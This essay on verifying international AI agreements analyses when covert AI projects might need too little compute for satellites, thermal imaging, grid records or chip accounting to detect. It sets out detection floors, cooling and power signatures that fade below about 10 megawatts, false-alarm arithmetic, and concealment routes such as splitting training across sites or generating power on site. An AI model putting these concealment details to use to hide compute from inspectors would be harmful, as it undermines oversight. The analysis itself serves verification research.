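# When covert AI research needs too little compute to be detected

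## The two quantities that a crossover forecast compares

Several research groups have proposed international agreements under which governments would limit or halt work on more powerful AI. Rival governments would not trust each other to comply, so each would need a way to verify what the others are doing. Most of the proposals rely on checking computing hardware, known as "compute". Training and testing AI systems takes specialised chips, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can look for the buildings and count the chips.

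Monitoring for computing facilities works only against projects that need a lot of hardware. A covert project, meaning AI research that someone hides from the other parties to an agreement that forbids or limits it, might need so little hardware that nobody could reliably find it. Better chips and algorithms reduce the amount needed every year. To forecast when monitoring will fail, one has to compare how much compute a covert project needs with the smallest facility that monitors can find.

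### Why agreements rely on compute

The technical inputs to AI systems are compute, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for governing AI through compute. It argued that compute is detectable, because work on frontier models (the most capable of the day) takes thousands of chips in large data centres with heavy cooling and power equipment. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms supply it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) repeats these points, adds that frontier AI cannot do without compute, and says that one Taiwanese company,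 TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Other resources would be worse to count than compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considered electricity and algorithms as alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored algorithms take up almost no physical space, so accounting for either would intrude much further into ordinary life.

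The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. They call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work takes thousands of them. Those conditions could change. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute governance works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using it takes a large data centre, and they saw long-run trends weakening each condition. They expected hardware and software progress to erode many compute controls over time, but gave no dates. They advised governments to use the compute they could still govern to prepare defences against what ungoverned compute would later make possible.

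Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of those innovations. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Analysts use the unit to add up different models of chip.) Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". He cautions against reading too much into the number, because many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in big ones. A team that wants to know whether its idea advances the frontier therefore has to test it at larger scale, where the work is easier to detect.

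### The requirement, the detection floor and the crossover

The *requirement* is the least computing capacity a covert project needs to gain a strategically significant result. The *detection floor* is the smallest facility or chip holding that a given monitoring method reliably finds. The *crossover* is the date on which the requirement falls below the detection floor. Before that date, any project with enough computing capacity to gain such a result is large enough for the method to find reliably.

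Both definitions need more detail before anyone can estimate the quantities. The requirement depends on the project's goal, since testing a new training method takes far less compute than training a large model with it. It also depends on how long the project can wait. A training run of 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) would occupy 10,000 H100-equivalents for about a day and a half if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. A hundred H100-equivalents would finish the same run in just under five months. A project with more time therefore has a lower requirement, and a figure given without a deadline means little.

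Each monitoring method has its own floor, and the parties would have to agree on what probability of detection counts as "reliably." Deliberate concealment raises the floor. Other methods may still detect a project that is below one method's floor. For example, a staff member can report a small laboratory as well as a large one, though a small laboratory has fewer staff who might.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a more general version of this idea, the *enforcement breaking point*, which is the compute threshold at which a policy stops solving the problem it was meant to solve. They divide enforcement into three jobs and ask how well each would work as violations require less compute.

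- **Preventing escape from the control regime**, which means making sure that chips in monitored facilities do nothing forbidden. Inspectors monitor each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole site, so a smaller requirement raises the cost of the job without defeating it.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition**, which means getting every new chip into a monitored facility. With so few manufacturers, inspectors can follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Secret factories might become feasible as the threshold drops, but a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the computing site it supplied.
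- **Detecting hidden capacity**, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to break first. In their terms, the detection floor is the breaking point of a method used in that search. Their analysis examines several facility sizes but does not estimate how fast the threshold moves from one to the next, which a crossover forecast must do. It also covers only specialised AI chips. If consumer graphics cards can do the same work, some breaking points will arrive sooner than the analysis implies.

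### Chips, megawatts, floor area and dollars

Chip records give a count of chips, electricity records give megawatts, and satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment. A forecaster has to convert the requirement and the floor into the same unit to compare them.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have a heat load of about 10 megawatts and occupy roughly 2,000 square metres. They took the power figure, one kilowatt per chip, from a server datasheet, so it may leave out the rest of the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of AI data centres, gives the usual corrections. Server power is multiplied by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads, which brings the site to between 14 and 16 megawatts. Epoch AI also estimates capital cost at around $30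 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including chips, buildings and land, so the site would cost between $300 million and $500 million. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, which implies some $310 million for the chips alone and is consistent with that range.

| Unit | A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, using H100s | What lowers the figure for a fixed result |
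|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 10,000 H100-equivalents | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Facility power | 10 to 16 megawatts | Algorithmic efficiency, performance per watt |
| Floor area | About 2,000 square metres | Algorithmic efficiency, more computing capacity per square metre |
| Capital cost | $300 million to $500 million | Algorithmic efficiency, price-performance |

Better algorithmic efficiency lowers every row because a project needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. Hardware progress lowers only some rows. Higher performance per watt (computing capacity per unit of electrical power) reduces the electricity supply and cooling plant a project needs. Better price-performance (capacity per dollar) reduces its cost, which affects who can afford a covert project more than who can detect one. Neither changes the requirement in H100-equivalents, since that unit already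 measures capacity, but a newer chip may count as several H100s, so a project may need fewer physical chips.

The detection floor also changes over time. Suppose that some method reliably finds any site drawing 10 megawatts. If each H100 draws one kilowatt, a site at that threshold holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. Once chips deliver twice as much computing per watt, it holds 20,000, so the amount of compute that can sit just below the floor doubles even if monitoring stays the same. Measured in H100-equivalents, better chips therefore raise the detection floor, while better algorithms reduce the compute that the research requires.

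Forecasters can easily count the same progress twice. In a forecast measured in megawatts, gains in performance per watt should lower the requirement and leave the detection floor unchanged. In one measured in H100-equivalents, they should raise the floor and leave the requirement unchanged. Gains in price-performance should not be multiplied by gains in performance per watt, because the two are largely the same improvement. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time, so the dollars and watts behind each unit of compute have fallen roughly together.

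Training methods that need less communication between chips would let a project divide the same total compute among several sites. A detection floor that applies to single facilities would then overstate what monitors can catch.

### A fixed capability or a moving frontier

The phrase "strategically significant" is the hardest part of the requirement's definition. It has two natural readings, and the same technical progress raises the requirement under one and lowers it under the other.

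Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the underlying mechanism, adapting earlier work on data efficiency. Let *i* be a developer's spending on training. Hardware turns that spending into operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance is therefore *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and both functions improve over time. If *p* stays fixed, the spending needed to reach it falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. If *i* stays fixed, the performance it buys rises, which they call the performance effect. This also benefits the biggest spenders, who can stay ahead even as others reach their earlier performance.

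On the *fixed-capability* reading, a covert project succeeds when it reaches a set level of capability, whatever anyone else has by then. The access effect applies, so the compute requirement falls. Scher and colleagues use this reading. They start from a historical estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, and conclude that the cluster size at which monitoring starts must fall at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous.

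Under the *frontier-relative* reading, the project succeeds only if it keeps pace with the best systems that others are building in the open. The compute this requires can rise. Sastry and colleagues write that the compute needed for a GPT-4 level of ability would fall while the compute needed for a frontier level rose. To give an idea of the speed, Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to about 760,000 in May 2026.

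A crossover forecast has no definite answer unless the forecaster specifies which reading of the requirement it uses. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the requirement today is 100,000 H100-equivalents and the floor is a constant 10,000. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the crossover comes in a little over two years. If the project must instead keep up a constant fraction of the largest open data centre, and those data centres go on doubling every seven months, then after two years it needs more than a million H100-equivalents, and the gap between the requirement and the floor is still growing.

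Which reading is right depends on the agreement's purpose. If a capability is dangerous in itself, say because it would help someone design a pathogen or because the system might escape human control, it remains dangerous even when a better system exists elsewhere. Scher and colleagues argue similarly about hardware, that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the world's stock. If the worry is that a rival will gain a military or economic edge, secretly matching last year's models may achieve little. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a slight lead can bring outsized rewards in direct competition. But they also describe performance ceilings, beyond which further improvement hardly matters for a given task, so the leaders' advantage shrinks and smaller actors catch up. If a task's ceiling is low enough, the frontier-relative reading understates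 the threat from a covert project.

Baker and colleagues think that preventing a specific capability indefinitely is probably unviable. They would instead have verification oversee the newest systems, so that governments can understand them and build defences before the same abilities spread. They define large-scale AI work as using thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they avoid tying "high-end" to today's chips because what is now an industrial quantity of compute may later be within reach of consumers. A small covert cluster that reproduces an old capability would not count as a failure of such a regime.

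That option exists only while the frontier is moving. Under a full halt, keeping pace with the frontier is the same as reaching a fixed capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this case with a country that is six months behind the leader when the leader pauses. The country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started immediately, but only 5.7 months if it started two years into the pause, because both countries' stocks of compute would have kept growing. These numbers are illustrative and assume that compute doubles every six months, but the time needed would fall as long as compute keeps growing, whatever the rate.

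The fixed-capability reading is therefore the right one for an agreement that halts research, unless countries outside the agreement keep advancing. But the forecast's starting point is hard to set, because the capability that such an agreement is mainly meant to prevent is beyond any system that exists when the halt begins. As Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would reach it.

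## What satellite images and electricity records can find

Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. A large computing site therefore needs a large electricity supply and a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed remote sensing and energy monitoring as ways to find unauthorised data centres. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring power consumption. The proposals do not work out how small a site these methods can find, and most of the direct evidence comes from people who catalogue data centres that nobody is hiding.

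### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's database now covers 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power used by the computing equipment alone. Its researchers usually start from a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then use satellite images to locate the site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they discover sites in the images without a lead, as when they were looking for one of Meta's sites in an Ohio business park and found two more that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

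According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units, which look from above like rectangular boxes topped with fans, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row along the building's side. A nearby substation connects the site to the electricity grid. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less across. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser, but they come often and are detailed enough to date land clearing and construction.

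The researchers then convert the cooling equipment into power. They fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

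The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole facility's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI uses its usual range of 1.2 to 1.4 here, with the lower figure for the largest cloud companies.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these figures to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers count three gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the listed flow implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

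Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure to compare against, the predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that figure, and a further analysis put 80 percent of its IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding bigger errors. The method also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

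Still, an error of 1.4 times would move the forecast crossover date by less than four months if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume.

Power is easier to estimate than compute. Epoch AI usually infers which chips are at a site from who owns it and what that company had bought by the previous quarter. For the whole Omaha campus, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then supply about 2.7 times as much compute. Inspectors who found an undeclared building would not know whose chips were inside or how old they were, so even with an exact figure for its power, their estimate of its compute could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

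### How much of the world's compute Epoch AI has located

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Earlier in the year, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to put the share at 15 percent of 20.2 million AI chips. The two figures are in different units, so the growth is hard to state exactly. But such a rapid rise suggests that many sites were missing because Epoch AI had not yet investigated them.

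Satellites might therefore find some of the other 54 percent, because Epoch AI works mainly through the biggest sites, concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. But the 46 percent does not prove that a search for a covert project would succeed, because the average site in the database has about 157 megawatts of IT power, many times what such a project might need. Epoch AI says that some data centres will be too obscure for any news story or database to mention, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

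Even a large AI data center can be hard to identify in satellite images. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips use more power in the same space.

### Confirming a known site and searching for an unknown one

Checking a suspected building is much easier than searching a country. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), an imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database tested ordinary optical images on two known sites. One was a 100-megawatt data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show that the foundations were unfinished,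 and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The other was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the analyst could identify the substations, gas turbines, generators and two kinds of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's power estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300.

Even so, the analyst concluded that optical imagery is not well suited to finding unknown data centres. Many data halls look too generic to stand out, and their supporting equipment varies between companies and countries. Smaller data centres may sit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings, without any of the usual features. Clouds can block the view, and sharp, recent images are expensive. The report gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, imaging a country the size of China once would cost about $144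 million. A government with its own satellites would not pay those prices, but it would still need people or software to examine the images.

Data centres are easiest to detect during construction. They usually take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, and clearing the land changes an area wide enough to show up even in coarse satellite images. The outside changes little once the building is finished, so monitoring should work better against sites built after an agreement starts than against those that already exist.

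*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took addresses from commercial records, then checked images by eye to see whether each point fell on a building that could plausibly be a data centre. Although the companies had no reason to mislead researchers, the paper warns that the images may be out of date, that an address may belong to another building on the same campus, and that new sites may not appear at all.

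### One test of an image classifier

The figure of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes up often in discussions of the detection floor. It rests largely on one program, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

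Four misses are only weak evidence that the classifier fails on small sites. Even if its true success rate on them were 50 percent, it would miss four out of four about one time in sixteen. None of the four sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the sample doesn't show how well the classifier works in that range. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to weigh, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites behind it. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74 percent, and thirty out of thirty with a rate as low as 90 percent.

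They also do not give a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly labels as data centres. Without one, nobody can tell how the program would perform in a search of a whole country.

The most important limitation is that the sample consisted of known facilities whose owners had made no effort to disguise them. The test shows that a program can recognise a typical data centre of 10 megawatts or more in satellite images, but it did not measure how well the program would detect one whose owner expects satellite surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable facility.

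### How the outward signs fade with size

Cooling engineering gives a better reason to expect a floor near 10 megawatts. Large sites use different cooling equipment from small ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare that equipment with official US statistics on commercial buildings.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 100 megawatts. This is the scale of the Ajman project. The cooling plant and power supply at such a site are hard to overlook.

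A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove 10 megawatts of heat. It does this with tall arrays of cooling towers on the ground or with large water-cooled chiller plants, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. An array of cooling towers looks out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres, because few buildings that small have even one. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

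The 2,000-square-metre figure assumes dense packing. Ajman's announced footprint is 100,000 square metres for 100 megawatts, and at that ratio a 10-megawatt site would cover 10,000 square metres. A site that size is still well below the size at which cooling towers become common.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the standard designs have no cooling towers. They use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices use them too. Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller plant on a small or mid-sized building unremarkable. Their own numbers support this less firmly than they imply, because central chillers appear on only 3 percent of US commercial buildings, the same share as for cooling towers on smaller buildings. Since those 3 percent hold 19 percent of all commercial floor space, chillers must be rarer still on small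 buildings. But the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so even 3 percent of them is more than 170,000 to check. The larger site stands out mainly because of the size and layout of its equipment.

A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and ordinary packaged air conditioning can cool it. The same kind of equipment is on 43 percent of US commercial buildings, so nothing on the outside distinguishes the site.

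| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How common the equipment is on US commercial buildings | Satellite detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Not estimated | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² | Mostly works |
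| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | On 43% of buildings | No distinctive sign |

The sizes in the first column assume one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so each row will correspond to more compute as performance per watt improves.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and can take them from the side as well as from above. These pictures still show only the exterior, so they have the same difficulty with small facilities. A government can also refuse aircraft and drones entry to its airspace, whereas satellites don't need permission to pass overhead. Ground sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be near the suspect building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching.

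Outside observation does not show what a data centre's computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that satellite information is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Baker and colleagues therefore expect images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

### Thermal imaging from orbit

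Optical images show whether a site has cooling equipment, and thermal images can show whether the equipment is working. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for a building that stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day, which takes several images at different hours. A data centre may show this pattern because its chips run and receive cooling around the clock, while most other buildings warm up and cool down.

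Commercial thermal imaging from space improved during 2026. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March, and the Federation of American Scientists gives its resolution as up to 3.5 metres. HotSat-2 began commercial operations in June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). In December, SatVu released the first images from HotSat-2's successor, HotSat-3 (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026).

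In a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 metres, each pixel covers about 12 square metres of ground. A 2,000-square-metre building, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, fills around 160 pixels, so an analyst could tell a hot cooling plant from a cooler roof. A site one-tenth as large fills about 16 pixels. A standard shipping container is narrower than one pixel, so its heat would blend with the heat of whatever is next to it.

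The published examples concern buildings whose location and purpose were already known. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu advertises thermal images to investors as a way to see when a data centre starts operating. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland campus that had all its rooftop cooling in place and a reported start date of October 2025, but was judged not to be operating in a 2026 thermal review.

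Thermal imaging is valuable for an agreement that requires data centres to shut down, since inspectors could check from orbit that a closed site stays cold. The ability to monitor a known site is weaker evidence that thermal imaging can find unknown ones, because bakeries, laundries and cold stores give off heat too. To estimate its detection floor, somebody would have to run it over a large area and count both the data centres it found and the other warm buildings misidentified as data centres.

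### Electricity records and the false-alarm problem

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. A data centre's consumption is high and nearly constant, so it stands out in its utility's records. This steady level can be below full capacity. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

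Other activities besides computing also have a flat load. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the large continuous users of electricity, along with some hospital and university campuses. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A one-megawatt computing site could be mistaken for a hotel, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange, among other things. A site using a tenth of a megawatt could go unnoticed among millions of commercial customers in the United States alone.

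The usefulness of any detector depends on how many innocent sites it has to sort through. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, with 70 percent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They thought the first range was probably too low because it left out many sites in China and many that companies run for themselves. Bordelon, of Princeton University's library, describes a commercial database that listed more than 13,000 data centres worldwide in early 2026. That count is of the same order as the second range, though the database does not use the same size cut-off.

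Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of covert AI sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other sites, and that the world has exactly one covert site. If the detector checks every data centre above 10 megawatts, it raises between 3 and 13 false alarms, so any given alarm has a 7 to 23 percent chance of being correct. If it checks every data centre above 0.1 megawatts, it raises 100 to 300 false alarms, and the chance falls to between 0.3 and 1 percent.

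| Sites to sort through | False alarms at 95% accuracy | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW (335 to 1,325) | 17 to 66 | 3 to 13 | 0 to 1 |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW (10,000 to 30,000) | 500 to 1,500 | 100 to 300 | 10 to 30 |
| One million commercial buildings | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last row uses a round number for illustration, but it is the most realistic row for a small covert site. The first two rows assume that inspectors have a list of data centres and only need to find out which of them is breaking the rules. A hidden site would not be on that list, so inspectors would have to look for it among buildings in general. Nobody has measured a detector on that task, so the accuracy figures in the table are hypothetical.

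Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on how much work it takes to clear them. An inspectorate that could make 500 visits a year would clear 13 false alarms in under two weeks, 300 in about seven months, and 10,000 in twenty years.

Three things would reduce the number of visits inspectors have to make. Owners would declare most data centres when they joined an agreement, and inspectors could cross those off. Inspectors would need to revisit a cleared building only if something about it changed. They could also require two kinds of evidence before making a visit. If satellite images and electricity records each wrongly flagged 1 percent of buildings, and the errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000, or 100 buildings in a million. Requiring both would still catch 98 percent of covert sites.

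Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, but that seems too optimistic. A hospital or cold store needs cooling day and night, so it has both large cooling equipment and a flat electricity load. A building that causes a false alarm with one method will therefore often cause one with the other. The true number of false alarms would be between 100 and 10,000, and narrowing that range would take a trial on real buildings.

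Grid records have two further limits. They belong to utilities, so a foreign government can use them only if the country it is checking cooperates. They also omit any power that a site generates for itself. On-site generation is not suspicious in itself, because it has become an ordinary commercial choice for AI companies that cannot wait for a grid connection, but it does leave other traces. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15, and xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained. Epoch AI expects almost every data centre with its own power plant to connect to the grid eventually, but a covert project might never do so.

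### Deliberate concealment and secret capabilities

The sites discussed so far had owners who were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that well-hidden data centres with strong operational security would be hard to find with imagery and inspections.

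The range is a judgement, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that it is very uncertain. No experiment supports it, not even one as small as Clymer's test. They also derive a rough ceiling of about a million chips from the number with no known owner, but that is far too high to narrow the range. The uncertainty greatly affects when the crossover comes. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the crossover comes about two years earlier with a floor of 100,000 H100-equivalents than with a floor of 10,000.

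Intelligence agencies could also detect smaller amounts of compute than open research suggests. They have better satellites than the companies that sell images to Epoch AI, and they can combine images with intercepted communications and human sources. Koopmanschap and Barten note that agencies may have capabilities missing from public work, and that outsiders can hardly estimate what all the methods would achieve together.

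Automation might help agencies most with the search for sites. An article in The Cipher Brief, a US publication on national security, proposes a system in which an analyst types a description of a kind of site and software looks for matches in images of the whole globe, including places no one has labelled. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection of data centres as still mainly conceptual, because it would need a large number of training images and data centres resemble other industrial buildings. Such software would make it less work to examine every building in a country, but it could not pick out a 100-kilowatt site that looks like its neighbours from the outside.

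## What chip accounting can and cannot close

A search for buildings gets harder as the buildings get smaller. Chip accounting avoids that difficulty by starting at the factory. Inspectors add up the AI chips that manufacturers have made and compare the total with the chips whose owner and location they know:

unlocated chips = chips made − chips failed or retired − chips located

Chip accounting does not depend on facility size, because a thousand missing chips leave the same gap in the total whether they sit in one hall or in fifty offices. Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking new chips stops working, although they expect diversion to get easier as a project needs fewer chips. The accounting puts an upper bound on the total hidden capacity but does not show where it is, so inspectors have to find it by other means.

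The remainder is also a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in any of them can be larger than the remainder itself.

### How well outsiders know each term

The number of chips made is the easiest term to establish, because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory at scale, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could count output at several of these steps and compare the results. If a factory understated its processor output, another company's records would show more memory sold than the reported processors could account for.

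Outsiders can get a fair estimate of AI chip sales without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds up sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and news coverage. Nvidia is by far the largest seller, with more than 13 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

China's own chip output would be the hardest for a foreign government to check, and it is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly for lack of high-bandwidth memory. Even so, if Nvidia sold as much in 2026 as in all earlier years combined, Huawei could produce up to 520,000 H100-equivalents.

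Retired chips are harder to count because a scrapped chip and a diverted one both disappear from the owner's racks. If owners have retired 5 percent of a stock of 20 million chips, and inspectors' estimate of the number retired is off by a fifth, the error is 200,000 chips.

The best open evidence for the last term, chips located, is Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Using that data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, have a known owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to a mixed group of other owners.

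Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error of about one million H100-equivalents and described it as around 5 percent of its total, which implies a total near 20 million. If the units are H100-equivalents, the 15 percent of the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten placed in known facilities can be compared with Epoch AI's newer figure of 46 percent.

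Most of the 3.36 million probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, and there are at least dozens more. The rest include government-backed projects, companies that buy chips for their own use, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten set a rough ceiling of a million hidden chips because they judge that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million. The April error was at least as large as that ceiling. It arose because Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category.

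### Owner, location and user

"Traced to an owner" also means less than it seems to, because nobody followed 15.7 million chips to their buyers. For Nvidia's biggest customers, Epoch AI starts from the company's disclosures that its top four or five accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the result slightly to match what each customer reports spending on equipment. This works well for estimating how much compute Microsoft owns, but it does not identify individual chips. An inspectorate with legal powers could instead start from invoices and serial numbers.

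Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, because large American companies often build data centres abroad. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out which country the chips are in. Open researchers can name an owner for 78 percent of the stock, but they have placed only about 46 percent of world capacity at a particular site.

Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and it can take months more before the chips are running in a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this delay at one and a half to six months for Nvidia's chips. If the world's stock doubled every year and the delay were three months, about 16 percent of all chips ever sold, or 3.2 million out of 20 million, would not yet be running at any given time.

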